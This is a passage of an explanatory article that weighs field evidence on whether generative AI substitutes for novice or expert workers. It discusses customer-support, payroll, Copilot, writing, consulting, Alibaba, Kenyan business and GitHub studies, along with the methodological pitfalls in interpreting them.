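# Does generative AI substitute for novices or for experts? How to judge the field evidence

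## What it means for AI to substitute for novices or for experts

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce text, computer code or images. Its use at work spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since tried to measure its effects on people who do similar work. Much of their research is about whether it helps workers who are new to a job more than those who have mastered it, and which group employers will want fewer of.

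Two findings seem to conflict, but one measures output per worker and the other measures jobs, and the two need not move together. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant. The least skilled fifth of agents went on to solve 36 percent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined American payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of the same age group in less exposed occupations. So the workers who gain most from AI once employed look like the ones employers have become slower to hire.

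### Substitutes and complements

A novice is a worker with little experience or low measured skill in a job, and an expert is one with long experience or high measured skill in the same job. AI substitutes for either group if better or cheaper AI lowers employers' demand for its members at given wages, and complements the group if better or cheaper AI raises that demand. The definition holds wages fixed because a fall in demand can lower pay instead of employment. If employers want fewer novices and novices accept lower pay, the number employed may hardly change even though AI has substituted for them.

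Suppose customers send a support desk 1,200 questions a day. Ten novices answer 60 each and six experts answer 100 each. Novices earn $120 a day and experts earn $200, so each answer costs $2 whether a novice or an expert writes it. An AI assistant then raises each novice's output to 80 answers a day but doesn't change the experts' output. A novice's answer now costs $1.50, not counting the price of the software.

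The effect on hiring depends on more than the productivity gain. If half the questions still need an expert, the desk keeps its six experts but needs only seven and a half novices, instead of ten, for the other 600. AI has then substituted for novices by making them a third more productive. If the assistant also lets novices handle the experts' questions, the cheapest staff is fifteen novices and no experts, which makes AI a complement to novices and a substitute for experts. The desk may also cut its prices and attract more customers. If it keeps its six experts, it will need more than its original ten novices only if the number of questions left to novices grows from 600 to more than 800.

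Headcount equals output divided by output per worker, *a*. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If labour is the only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, sales grow in proportion to *a*^ε and the number of workers in proportion to *a*^(ε−1). Higher productivity therefore raises employment only if ε is greater than 1. In the payroll paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise note that higher productivity in an occupation can raise or reduce employment, depending partly on how elastic the demand for its output is.

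Automation concerns tasks, whereas substitution concerns workers. AI automates a task when it does what a person did before, rather than helping the person do it. A task can be automated while employment in the occupation rises, as happened with bank tellers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes how cash machines took over handing out cash in American banks in the 1970s and 1980s. The number of branches grew, total employment of tellers rose, and tellers moved on to explaining financial services. More recently, banking has moved online and teller jobs have declined.

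Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, write that in experiments generative AI "complements less-experienced workers by boosting their productivity", but they study the fall in junior employment at firms that adopt it. The two claims are consistent if "complements" refers to output.

### Who produces more, whose knowledge, and who gets hired

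People debating whether AI substitutes for novices or for experts tend to merge three questions: who produces more with AI, whose knowledge the AI reproduces, and whom firms then hire. The customer-support study answers the first question, gives good evidence on the second, and leaves the third open.

The firm that built the assistant trained it on past customer chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. Its suggestions therefore passed the best agents' habits on to everyone, and weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The strongest agents, who were now being advised to use their own methods, solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. The extra output came from novices using knowledge that the software had drawn largely from experts. The Congressional Research Service describes this as expertise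 shifting from skilled employees to their employers.

An expert may have less to offer an employer once the software contains the expert's methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether the company acted on this, because they had no data on wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of the people the company hired. They say firms might respond by hiring more of the newly productive novices or by developing stronger AI that replaces them altogether.

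Brynjolfsson's two papers lean toward different answers about which kind of knowledge AI can replace. Codified knowledge is written down and can be taught from documents, while tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down. In the support paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI can pick up tacit knowledge because it learns from examples without needing explicit instructions, which would put the expert's advantage at risk. In the payroll paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the core of formal education, and complements the tacit knowledge of senior staff. That would put the recent graduate's advantage at risk. Both accounts could be right about different jobs, because chat logs record nearly all of a support agent's skill, but there is probably no such complete record of how someone manages people or negotiates in person.

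A survey by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fits the second account. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience gave a figure about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The evidence is weak because the respondents were regular users of one product, about 30 percent of them worked in computing or mathematics, and they were judging how replaceable they themselves were.

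### Who counts as a novice

No dataset records "novice" directly. Each study uses whatever its records contain.

| Data | Novice | Expert | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support records | Shortest time in the job, or bottom fifth on past performance | More than a year in the job, or top fifth on past performance | Problems solved per hour |
| Payroll records | Aged 22 to 25 | Older age groups | Number employed |
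| Résumés | Entry or junior rank | Associate rank and above | Number employed |

The performance score in the support study averages an agent's rankings for speed, problems resolved and customer satisfaction. The study compared agents by skill while holding time in the job constant, then by time in the job while holding skill constant, and found that low skill and inexperience were each associated with larger gains. The payroll study uses age as a stand-in for both, so it cannot separate them. The résumé study uses ranks from Revelio Labs, a data company that derives them from a person's job title, employer, industry, work history and age.

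These definitions can classify the same person differently. A 45-year-old who retrained and joined the support desk last week is a novice in the first dataset but an experienced worker in the second. A 24-year-old with two years on the desk and the team's best scores is an expert in the first but an early-career worker in the second.

A larger mismatch is that the two findings concern different groups of people. The support study covers people who already had the job, 89 percent of them outside the United States and most of those in the Philippines. The payroll gap concerns American workers and comes mainly from reduced hiring. A tool can help everyone an employer hires even while the employer hires fewer people.

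### How researchers score exposure to AI

Payroll records do not show who uses AI, so researchers score each occupation for AI exposure, an estimate of the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The payroll and résumé studies both use a score from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). That paper takes its tasks from O\*NET, a database that divides about a thousand American occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed with no loss of quality.

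A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score, called beta, is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. For example, if a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, its beta is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, each scored the tasks and chose the same label about two-thirds of the time. The payroll paper uses GPT-4's ratings to sort occupations into quintiles, from least to most exposed. The raters had in mind models older than GPT-4, so the score is best read as a ranking of jobs, not a measure of what AI can do today.

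The scores have two other limits that matter for novices and experts. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate AI that helps a worker from AI that displaces one, so a high score could mean either. They also gave everyone in an occupation the same score. A 23-year-old software developer and a 50-year-old one count as equally exposed, even if AI can do most of the younger developer's paid work and little of the older one's.

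The Anthropic Economic Index measures actual use. It matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and labels each one as automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"), or augmentation, where the user and Claude work on the task together. The payroll study uses these labels to test whether employment fell more where people use AI to automate. The labels come closer than beta to measuring substitution, but they still describe conversations rather than employers' demand for staff.

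How automated a task looks also depends on the product. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session for the same output in Claude Code, its coding tool, contained one human prompt. In an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its chat website. So an occupation can look automated partly because of the software its workers prefer.

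### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

Researchers also need a group to compare the exposed group with. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change over time in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Take the payroll figures for ages 22 to 25 as an example. If employment in each group of occupations is set to 100 in November 2022, by June 2026 it was about 89 in the two most exposed quintiles and about 110 in the three least exposed. The changes are −11 and +10, a difference of −21 points. Dividing 21 by 110, the level the exposed group would have reached had it kept pace, gives the shortfall of 19 percent.

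Only 11 of those 21 points come from a fall in the exposed group's employment, and the rest come from growth in the other group. If the exposed group had stayed at 100 while the other grew to 123, the shortfall would also have been about 19 percent, even though exposed employment had not fallen.

The calculation shows the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups grew at the same rate in earlier years. If their growth rates already differed before generative AI arrived, the data contain a pre-trend, and some other cause may explain part of the gap. The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI. If graduates who cannot find work as programmers take jobs in less exposed occupations, employment is lower in the exposed group and higher in the comparison group, so the gap counts those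 graduates twice.

The customer-support study applies the same subtraction to agents with and without the assistant. Hosseini and Lichtinger apply it to firms that have adopted generative AI and firms that have not. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for staff to build generative AI into its operations. The comparison in the customer-support study is more convincing because shortages of training places and software licences did much to determine when an agent got the assistant, although managers chose who went first. Firms decide for themselves whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that would affect hiring even without it.

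### The order in which to check the evidence

It saves time to check a study in roughly this order, because a failure early on cannot be repaired by care later.

1. Look at the outcome. Output per hour shows who produces more with AI. For employers' demand, look for headcount, hiring or job adverts, preferably with pay alongside.
2. Find out who counts as a novice, and whether the data could show people whom firms decided not to hire.
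3. Ask what shows that anyone used AI. A company's record of who had access is strong evidence, a job advert is weaker, and an exposure score shows only that use was possible.
4. Examine the comparison group, including how it moved before AI arrived.
5. Consider what else reached the same workers at the same time, such as higher interest rates or the spread of remote work.
6. Leave the mechanism until last. Firms may hire fewer novices because AI does their tasks, because each novice now gets through more work, or because managers expect better AI soon, and a fall in headcount looks much the same in all three cases.

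## Reading the experiments in which novices gained most

The claim that AI helps novices more than experts rests largely on four studies, two of which took place on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer-support agents as they helped real customers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The 4,867 developers in those trials continued their usual projects, and some got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, earlier than others.

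The other two studies gave people set tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals online in early 2023 and paid them to write documents such as press releases and delicate emails. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on exercises that senior colleagues had designed to resemble client work.

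Set tasks make people easy to compare, because everyone answers the same questions and graders apply one standard. But the researchers choose the tasks, and may choose ones that suit AI. Noy and Zhang concede that their tasks required clear, fairly generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company, which suits ChatGPT. Studies of people at work capture the real mix of tasks, but output is harder to count. Cui and colleagues count pull requests, which are changes to shared code that a developer submits for review, and one can be much bigger than another.

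| Study | AI tool | Who counts as a novice | Novices' gain | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | Bottom fifth on past performance | 36% more problems solved per hour | None detectable |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Microsoft developers with less than the median time at the firm | 39% more pull requests per week | 13% more (the difference could be chance) |
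| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, early 2023 | People with a low grade on a first task | 1 to 2 grade points out of 7, and about 10 minutes | No change in grade, and about 10 minutes |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, spring 2023 | Bottom half on a first task | Larger rise in quality | Smaller but still sizeable rise in quality |

### Who got the AI, and who used it

Randomly assigning a tool should make the people who get it similar in other ways to those who don't. In the writing experiment, everyone wrote one text unaided. Noy and Zhang then told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT and said they could use it for a second text. The other half had to sign up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the same extra task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI. The control group took 27 minutes. The ChatGPT group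 took 11 minutes less, and their work was 18 percent better. About 10 to 20 percent of the control group used ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect of using it is probably larger.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a similar design. After a first exercise without AI, they randomly assigned consultants to continue without it, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting. In the exercise that suited AI, 385 consultants worked through 18 questions to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. Graders gave those without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10 and those with it averages between 5.7 and 5.9.

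Access to Copilot was also assigned at random, but nobody had to use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. The headline result of the three trials, 26 percent more pull requests a week, is therefore an estimate for developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Cui and colleagues calculated this figure by dividing the effect of the offer on output by the increase in use that the offer caused. For example, if an offer raises average output by 5 percent and gets an extra 20 percent of developers to use the tool, those users must have gained about 25 percent. The division also magnifies the uncertainty. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, output was 4.7 percent higher among developers offered Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 26 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 20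 points either way.

Apart from a small pilot, the customer-support rollout wasn't random. Managers chose which agents got the assistant, and those agents were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. If this difference is ignored, the estimated gain from the assistant is 0.47 problems an hour. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each agent's output with the same agent's earlier output and adjust for time in the job, the estimate falls to 0.30.

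Two more checks test whether managers' choices about who got access explain the gain. The pilot gave the assistant to a random half of about 50 agents and produced similar results, but the records of the other half are missing, so the comparison is with everyone else who lacked the assistant. The second check replaced the date each agent got access with the date the first person on the agent's team did, which should depend much less on a manager's opinion of that agent. This gave a gain of 0.55 problems an hour. Neither check suggests that favouritism created the gain, though the size of the gain is less certain than the usual "15 percent" implies.

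The developer trials give some idea of how far a comparison without random assignment can go wrong, because Cui and colleagues analysed the same developers both ways. At Microsoft, a difference-in-differences comparison of users and non-users put the gain at 8 percent, while the comparison based on random assignment put it at 27 percent. At Accenture, difference-in-differences gave the higher estimate, 53 percent against 18 percent. The estimates from random assignment are noisy, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance, but there is no simple rule for correcting the weaker method.

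### Luck and the top of the scale

All four studies measured skill or experience before people got the AI, or very close to that time. This timing is necessary because a later score would already include the tool's effect, but it isn't sufficient because even early scores partly reflect luck.

Two equally good consultants might each average 5 out of 10 over many exercises. On the first exercise, one has a bad day and scores 4, while the other has a good day and scores 6. On the next, each can expect to score 5. If they do, the "weak" consultant will have improved by 25 percent and the "strong" one will have slipped by 17 percent, without any effect from AI. This is called regression to the mean, and it produces the same pattern that people cite as evidence that AI helps novices most.

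Sorting the control group by the same score corrects for this, because luck in the first score doesn't carry over there either. Noy and Zhang did this. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 among writers without ChatGPT and 0.14 among writers with it, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it didn't predict it at all. Luck already lowers the correlation in the control group, so the further drop to 0.14 is due to ChatGPT.

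The BCG result is harder to interpret. The chart showing that the bottom half of consultants gained more than the top half includes only those who had GPT-4 and compares their scores before and after. Some of the bottom half's extra gain would have appeared without AI. It is unclear how much, but when Dell'Acqua and colleagues control for who had GPT-4, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first exercise scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second. Either the first exercise was a poor measure of lasting skill or GPT-4 evened out the differences between people, and probably both are true. This doesn't affect the estimate of GPT-4's average benefit, which comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

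Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced the role of luck by averaging each agent's performance over three months. They also plotted problems solved per hour for the bottom, middle and top third of agents. All three lines rose after agents got the assistant, whereas luck alone would have pulled the top third down. A general rise could still hide some regression to the mean, so their results by time in the job are more persuasive, because luck doesn't affect how long an agent has worked there. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, and agents with more than a year in the job had no measurable gain.

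Splitting developers by tenure gives weaker evidence that novices gained more. Cui and colleagues could make this split only in the Microsoft trial, where the median developer had been with the company for between two and four years, so many of the "short-tenure" developers were hardly beginners. If Copilot helped short-tenure and long-tenure developers equally, a gap as wide as the one found, 39 against 13 percent, would turn up about one time in five. Splitting developers by their output before the trial gives 33 against 24 percent, a gap even more consistent with chance.

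Offering Copilot to developers at Microsoft raised pull requests by 15 percent among those with short tenure and lowered them by 5 percent among the rest, a difference too large to be chance. But newer developers were also more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. By the end, 82 percent of them had tried it, compared with 72 percent of longer-serving developers. The Microsoft experiment is therefore good evidence that giving everyone access helped newer developers more, but only suggestive evidence that, among developers who use the tool, newer ones gain more.

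A scoring ceiling can also make novices appear to gain more. Graders in the writing experiment used a scale from 1 to 7, so someone who earned a 6 on the first text could improve by at most one point, while someone who earned a 3 could improve by four. People with high first grades kept them when they used ChatGPT, but we can't tell from the grades whether ChatGPT did nothing for their writing or the scale had no room to register an improvement. Time saved isn't limited by the scale, and strong and weak writers both saved about ten minutes, even though the weak writers' grades rose more.

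Ceilings matter less in the other studies. The BCG graders marked out of 10, and consultants with GPT-4 averaged less than 6, so they had plenty of room to score higher. Problems solved per hour and pull requests per week have no upper limit.

### Gains in percent and gains in units

Suppose AI raises a novice's output by 30 percent, from 1.5 cases an hour to 1.95, and an expert's by 20 percent, from 3.0 to 3.6. The novice gains more in percentage terms, but the expert gains more cases an hour (0.60 compared with 0.45), so the gap between them grows from 1.5 cases an hour to 1.65. A paper could truthfully report that AI narrowed the gap in relative terms or that it widened the gap in absolute terms.

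Whether an employer should look at the percentage gain or the number of extra cases depends on what it is short of. A firm with ten software licences and more work than it can handle will get more extra cases done by giving the licences to experts. A firm that can hire as many people as it likes will look at the cost per case, and the percentage gain determines how far AI lowers that cost. If the novice earns $15 an hour and the expert $30, a case costs $10 from either of them before AI. Afterwards it costs $7.69 from the novice and $8.33 from the expert, so the novice is cheaper per case even though the expert gained more cases.

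The customer-support result holds in both absolute and percentage terms. Agents in the bottom fifth gained 0.5 problems an hour, or 36 percent, while the top fifth had no significant gain by either measure. Percentage gains mean little in the writing experiment, because a grade of 6 isn't twice as good as a grade of 3.

Percentage gains also depend on the baseline, which is why two sets of figures circulate for the customer-support study. In their 2023 draft, which covered 5,179 agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 percent, and 34 percent for novice and low-skilled workers. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, which covers 5,172 agents, they put the average at 15 percent. The estimated gain is 0.30 problems an hour in both versions. They divided it by an average of 2.12 problems an hour in the draft, and in the journal version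 by 1.97, the average before agents got the assistant.

The 34 percent similarly became 36 percent because the draft's estimate was in logarithms and the journal version's is in problems per hour. NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* (2023), a summary of the draft, gives 35 percent, and the introduction to the final version gives 30 percent for a broader group of less skilled and less experienced agents. The finding did not change. The figures to quote are 15 percent on average and 36 percent for the bottom fifth.

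### How the suggestions helped novices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether novices on the support desk were borrowing the experts' methods by using software to score how similar two agents' messages were in meaning, from 0 to 1. When they compared agents in the bottom fifth with those in the top fifth, the score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. A single agent's messages from one month to the next scored only 0.67, so the assistant closed about half of the gap that it could reasonably have closed. Most of the change came from the weaker agents. This evidence is suggestive, because changes in what customers asked about could also have changed what agents wrote.

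Other details fit the same account. Agents followed only 38 percent of the suggestions they saw. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month still became 10 percent more productive, while those who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since agents chose whether to follow the suggestions. The assistant also helped most where agents were likely to lack practice. It shortened chats about the most common topics, payroll and account access, by around 10 percent and chats about moderately rare topics by 14 percent. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, while very rare problems gave the assistant too few examples to learn from.

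Agents who had the assistant from their first day took two months to reach 2.5 problems solved an hour, while agents without it took eight to ten months. A manager would want to know whether the faster group had learned the job or were only reading the assistant's suggestions from the screen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used system failures to test whether agents were learning from the assistant or merely copying its suggestions. During these outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, agents had to work alone. If they had merely been copying, their chats should have returned to their old length. Instead, the chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the agents had ever used AI. The gain was small for agents who had used the assistant for one month before an outage and larger for those who had used it for three. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from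 the start were faster during outages than before they had AI.

This is probably the best evidence in the four studies that a novice can become more skilled, but it is limited. Outages were rare, the chats during them may have been unusual, and the records show only how long those chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Three months is also too short to rule out the risk that people who rely on AI for years lose skills or never acquire them.

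Weak writers gained for a different reason in the writing experiment. The grades of people who used ChatGPT moved toward the grade of its raw output, which helped those who had started below it. Noy and Zhang recorded what people had on their screens each minute. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who said they had edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes doing so, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. Graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no better than the raw output did.

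In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT automated most of the writing, whereas the support assistant mostly helped agents do the work themselves. Both studies report that AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong workers, but an employer could draw quite different conclusions from them. If the text would be just as good without the novice, the novice's higher grade isn't a reason to hire one. Noy and Zhang say it isn't obvious whether their result points to AI displacing workers or augmenting them. They expect people to add more in real jobs, where the writer has to know the company and get the facts right.

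### When the suggestion is wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed an exercise to see what happens when AI gives a wrong answer. They gave 373 BCG consultants a spreadsheet of a company's results, along with notes from staff interviews, and asked which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4, given the same material and instructions, tended to give the wrong answer.

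Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6 percent did, and with GPT-4 and instruction in prompting, 60 percent did. The instruction might have made people trust the tool more, though the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only borderline significant. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a manager who judged juniors by how well they argued would have missed the drop in accuracy.

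Consultants with less time at the firm were also about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, after controlling for who had GPT-4. This doesn't establish that AI misled them more often than it misled their seniors, but it suggests that the larger gains for weaker consultants in the shoe exercise would not carry over to work in which someone has to notice that the answer is wrong. The experiment can't show how often such work comes up in consulting, because the researchers adjusted both exercises in advance until one suited GPT-4 and the other didn't.

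Experts can lose quality even when the AI's advice is reasonable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small drop in quality among the best support agents, and propose that the suggestions distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate answer instead of working out a better one. These agents followed more of the suggestions over time, as weaker agents did. That is awkward for the company because the assistant learns from its best agents' chats.

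### Whether the pattern has lasted

All the tools in these studies are old, so a reader in late 2026 has good reason to ask whether novices still gain most. The support assistant predates ChatGPT. The Copilot in the developer trials completed lines of code, whereas the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic measured typically ran from a single human prompt.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the customer-support study, but with random assignment. The researchers worked with the Chinese company Alibaba, whose shopping platform Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for online help with refunds, returns and similar problems. Alibaba gave randomly chosen agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers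 were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

Ni and colleagues ranked agents by the ratings customers had given them before the trial. The lowest-rated agents improved most, and lower-rated agents saw most of the time savings on whole chats. In the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have affected the top-rated agents in the control group too. A ceiling on the five-point rating scale can't explain the decline either, because it could only hide an improvement. The trial is therefore stronger evidence than the earlier study that an assistant can make good agents worse.

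Part of the reason seems to be how the work is organised. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the customer and replied more slowly later in the chat, and more of their customers got back in touch within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that had been working well. They also describe the agents in the trial as relatively junior, so "top performer" here means the best of a fairly new group rather than someone with long experience.

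The Alibaba trial has a sounder design and shows that the pattern extends to another company, country and kind of customer. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, because Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023. Ni and colleagues also cite Zhang and Narayandas's 2026 study of online chats, in which less experienced agents again gained more. Some trials in other kinds of work have found the reverse.

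A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the AI alone or the best human decision-makers. That finding is relevant to whether a firm should pair people with AI, but readers can't tell from it whether novices or experts benefit more.

### What the experiments hold fixed

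To measure what a tool does to someone's output, a researcher has to keep that person's job the same. The support company went on assigning chats to whichever agent was free, so novices and experts kept getting the same mix of questions. The writers and consultants got identical tasks whatever their rank. A firm that has bought an AI tool can change who does which work. It might give novices harder cases, or stop giving them the easy ones. Taobao had already partly done this, because its customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a human agent only if the chatbot fails. The Alibaba trial therefore measured how AI helps agents with the chats that the chatbot couldn't handle.

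The developer trials are a partial exception. Developers at Microsoft did the work that normally went with their rank, so the difference in gains between junior and senior staff reflects each group's actual tasks. But the trials ran for only two to eight months before everyone got Copilot, and Cui and colleagues measured code output rather than job vacancies.

None of the four studies can measure the output of people a firm decided not to hire, so their closest evidence on employment is the customer-support study's data on who left. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the assistant was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the share leaving, from a base of 25 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this result with more caution than their others, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay. The result also reflects novices'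 willingness to keep the job more than the company's wish to employ them. The only evidence on the company's need for workers is a rough calculation that it could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. The data don't show whether it cut hours or took on more customers.

Accenture abandoned another trial of Copilot after a large layoff hit 42 percent of the participants. Cui and colleagues leave it out of their main estimate because the data on who used Copilot are missing. Including it, with a cautious guess at those data, would lower the average gain from 26 to 21 percent. Nothing indicates that Copilot caused the layoff. But researchers comparing output have to treat lost jobs as missing data, even though anyone asking about substitution would want to count them.

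The experiment also didn't measure pay. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would be very different depending on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earn a lot, and grades and completion times can't show which would happen. In their paper, Noy and Zhang ask whether a company that uses ChatGPT to write advertisements would do best with one senior manager directing it or with ten junior staff writing prompts and editing the results. Each participant in their experiment wrote alone, so it could not compare these two ways of staffing.

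## Checking for cases in which experts gain more

Business owners have to decide what to ask an AI and what to do about the answer, while support agents and participants in writing experiments have little say over what they work on. In one trial with business owners and in some studies of programmers, the more skilled or experienced people did better with AI than the rest. The business trial deserves the most weight because it compared strong and weak performers under random assignment, whereas the results for programmers come mostly from records of what people chose to do.

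### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant that offered business advice. The trial lasted five months and involved 640 entrepreneurs, according to an earlier draft. The closest equivalent to a novice in this trial is an owner whose business was doing poorly beforehand, regardless of how long the owner had been trading.

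The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that started out weak did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, and those that started out strong may have done over 15 percent better. If each group made up half the sample, the average gain would be about 2.5 percent, which is hard to detect among small firms whose revenue varies from month to month.

The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for either group's result alone. Otis and colleagues estimate the difference at more than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary), but they write only that strong performers "may have benefited". Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because the comparison group also contained owners who had just had a bad month. The gap widens in both percent and dollars, because the weak businesses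 did worse and the strong ones, if anything, gained.

Strong and weak owners apparently asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, attributes the gap to strong owners carrying out advice specific to their business while weak owners followed generic recommendations. For example, a shopkeeper who asks how to sell more might get suggestions to cut prices and to stock something that workers at a nearby office keep asking for. Cutting prices is easy and sounds sensible for almost any shop, but a shop with thin margins can lose money by doing it.

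The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because nobody randomly assigned owners to follow one kind of advice. Strong owners may also have had more cash or better premises, which would have helped them carry out any plan.

The support desk differed from these businesses in two ways that probably helped its novices. Its assistant was trained on past chats about the company's own products, whereas GPT-4 had no information about a particular shop in Kenya beyond what the owner typed in. Support agents also usually hear from the customer within minutes if they pass on a bad suggestion, while a business owner who follows bad advice may not find out for weeks and may then attribute the poor results to something else, such as the weather.

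### Programmers before the spread of agents

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide among programmers in *Who is using AI to code?*, an observational study. They trained software to recognise functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by AI, then applied it to code that 160,097 developers had contributed to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of the functions that American developers contributed in the programming language Python.

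Daniotti and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each American developer with the same developer at other times. Going from no AI use to using it for 29 percent of code was associated with 3.6 percent more commits, or saved changes to code, per quarter. The increase came entirely from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2 percent, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. Yet the newest users of GitHub, which hosts the projects, used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the longest-standing users.

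This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one in the 2025 draft. In the draft, Daniotti and colleagues estimated an overall gain of 2.4 percent and reasoned that heavier use by less experienced programmers would, other things equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior workers. That follows only if the same amount of AI use helps everyone equally. In the published paper, they estimate the gains for the two groups separately and warn that AI may widen skill gaps instead. People still quote the draft's figures, so it is worth checking which version an article cites.

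Comparing developers with themselves removes lasting differences such as talent, but not temporary ones. Someone with a quiet quarter at work might try a new AI tool and also write more open-source code, and the comparison would attribute the effect of the free time to the tool. The software that detects AI-written code also makes mistakes, which blurs the contrast between heavy and light use and pulls the estimated effect toward zero. If it makes more mistakes on beginners' code, it could hide some of their gain. Commits measure the amount of code, not its quality, so a senior developer's gain could come with better or worse code.

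In the Copilot trials, which covered some of the same years, newer developers instead appeared to gain more. Those trials used random assignment, which is an advantage, but their estimates by experience level were noisy. The two sets of results may also concern different kinds of novice. Microsoft had selected its recent hires, who could program but didn't yet know the company's code, whereas many people who have just joined GitHub are probably still learning to program. An assistant that completes lines of code might help most when the user can recognise a good line but doesn't know the project well, in which case the largest gains would be in the middle of the experience range. This is a guess, and testing it would require a trial that included both kinds of novice.

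If senior developers do gain more from AI, the hiring and productivity findings for software don't conflict, because employers would be hiring fewer juniors in a field where AI adds less to a junior's output than to a senior's. The Copilot trials are the main reason to doubt this explanation.

### Working with coding agents

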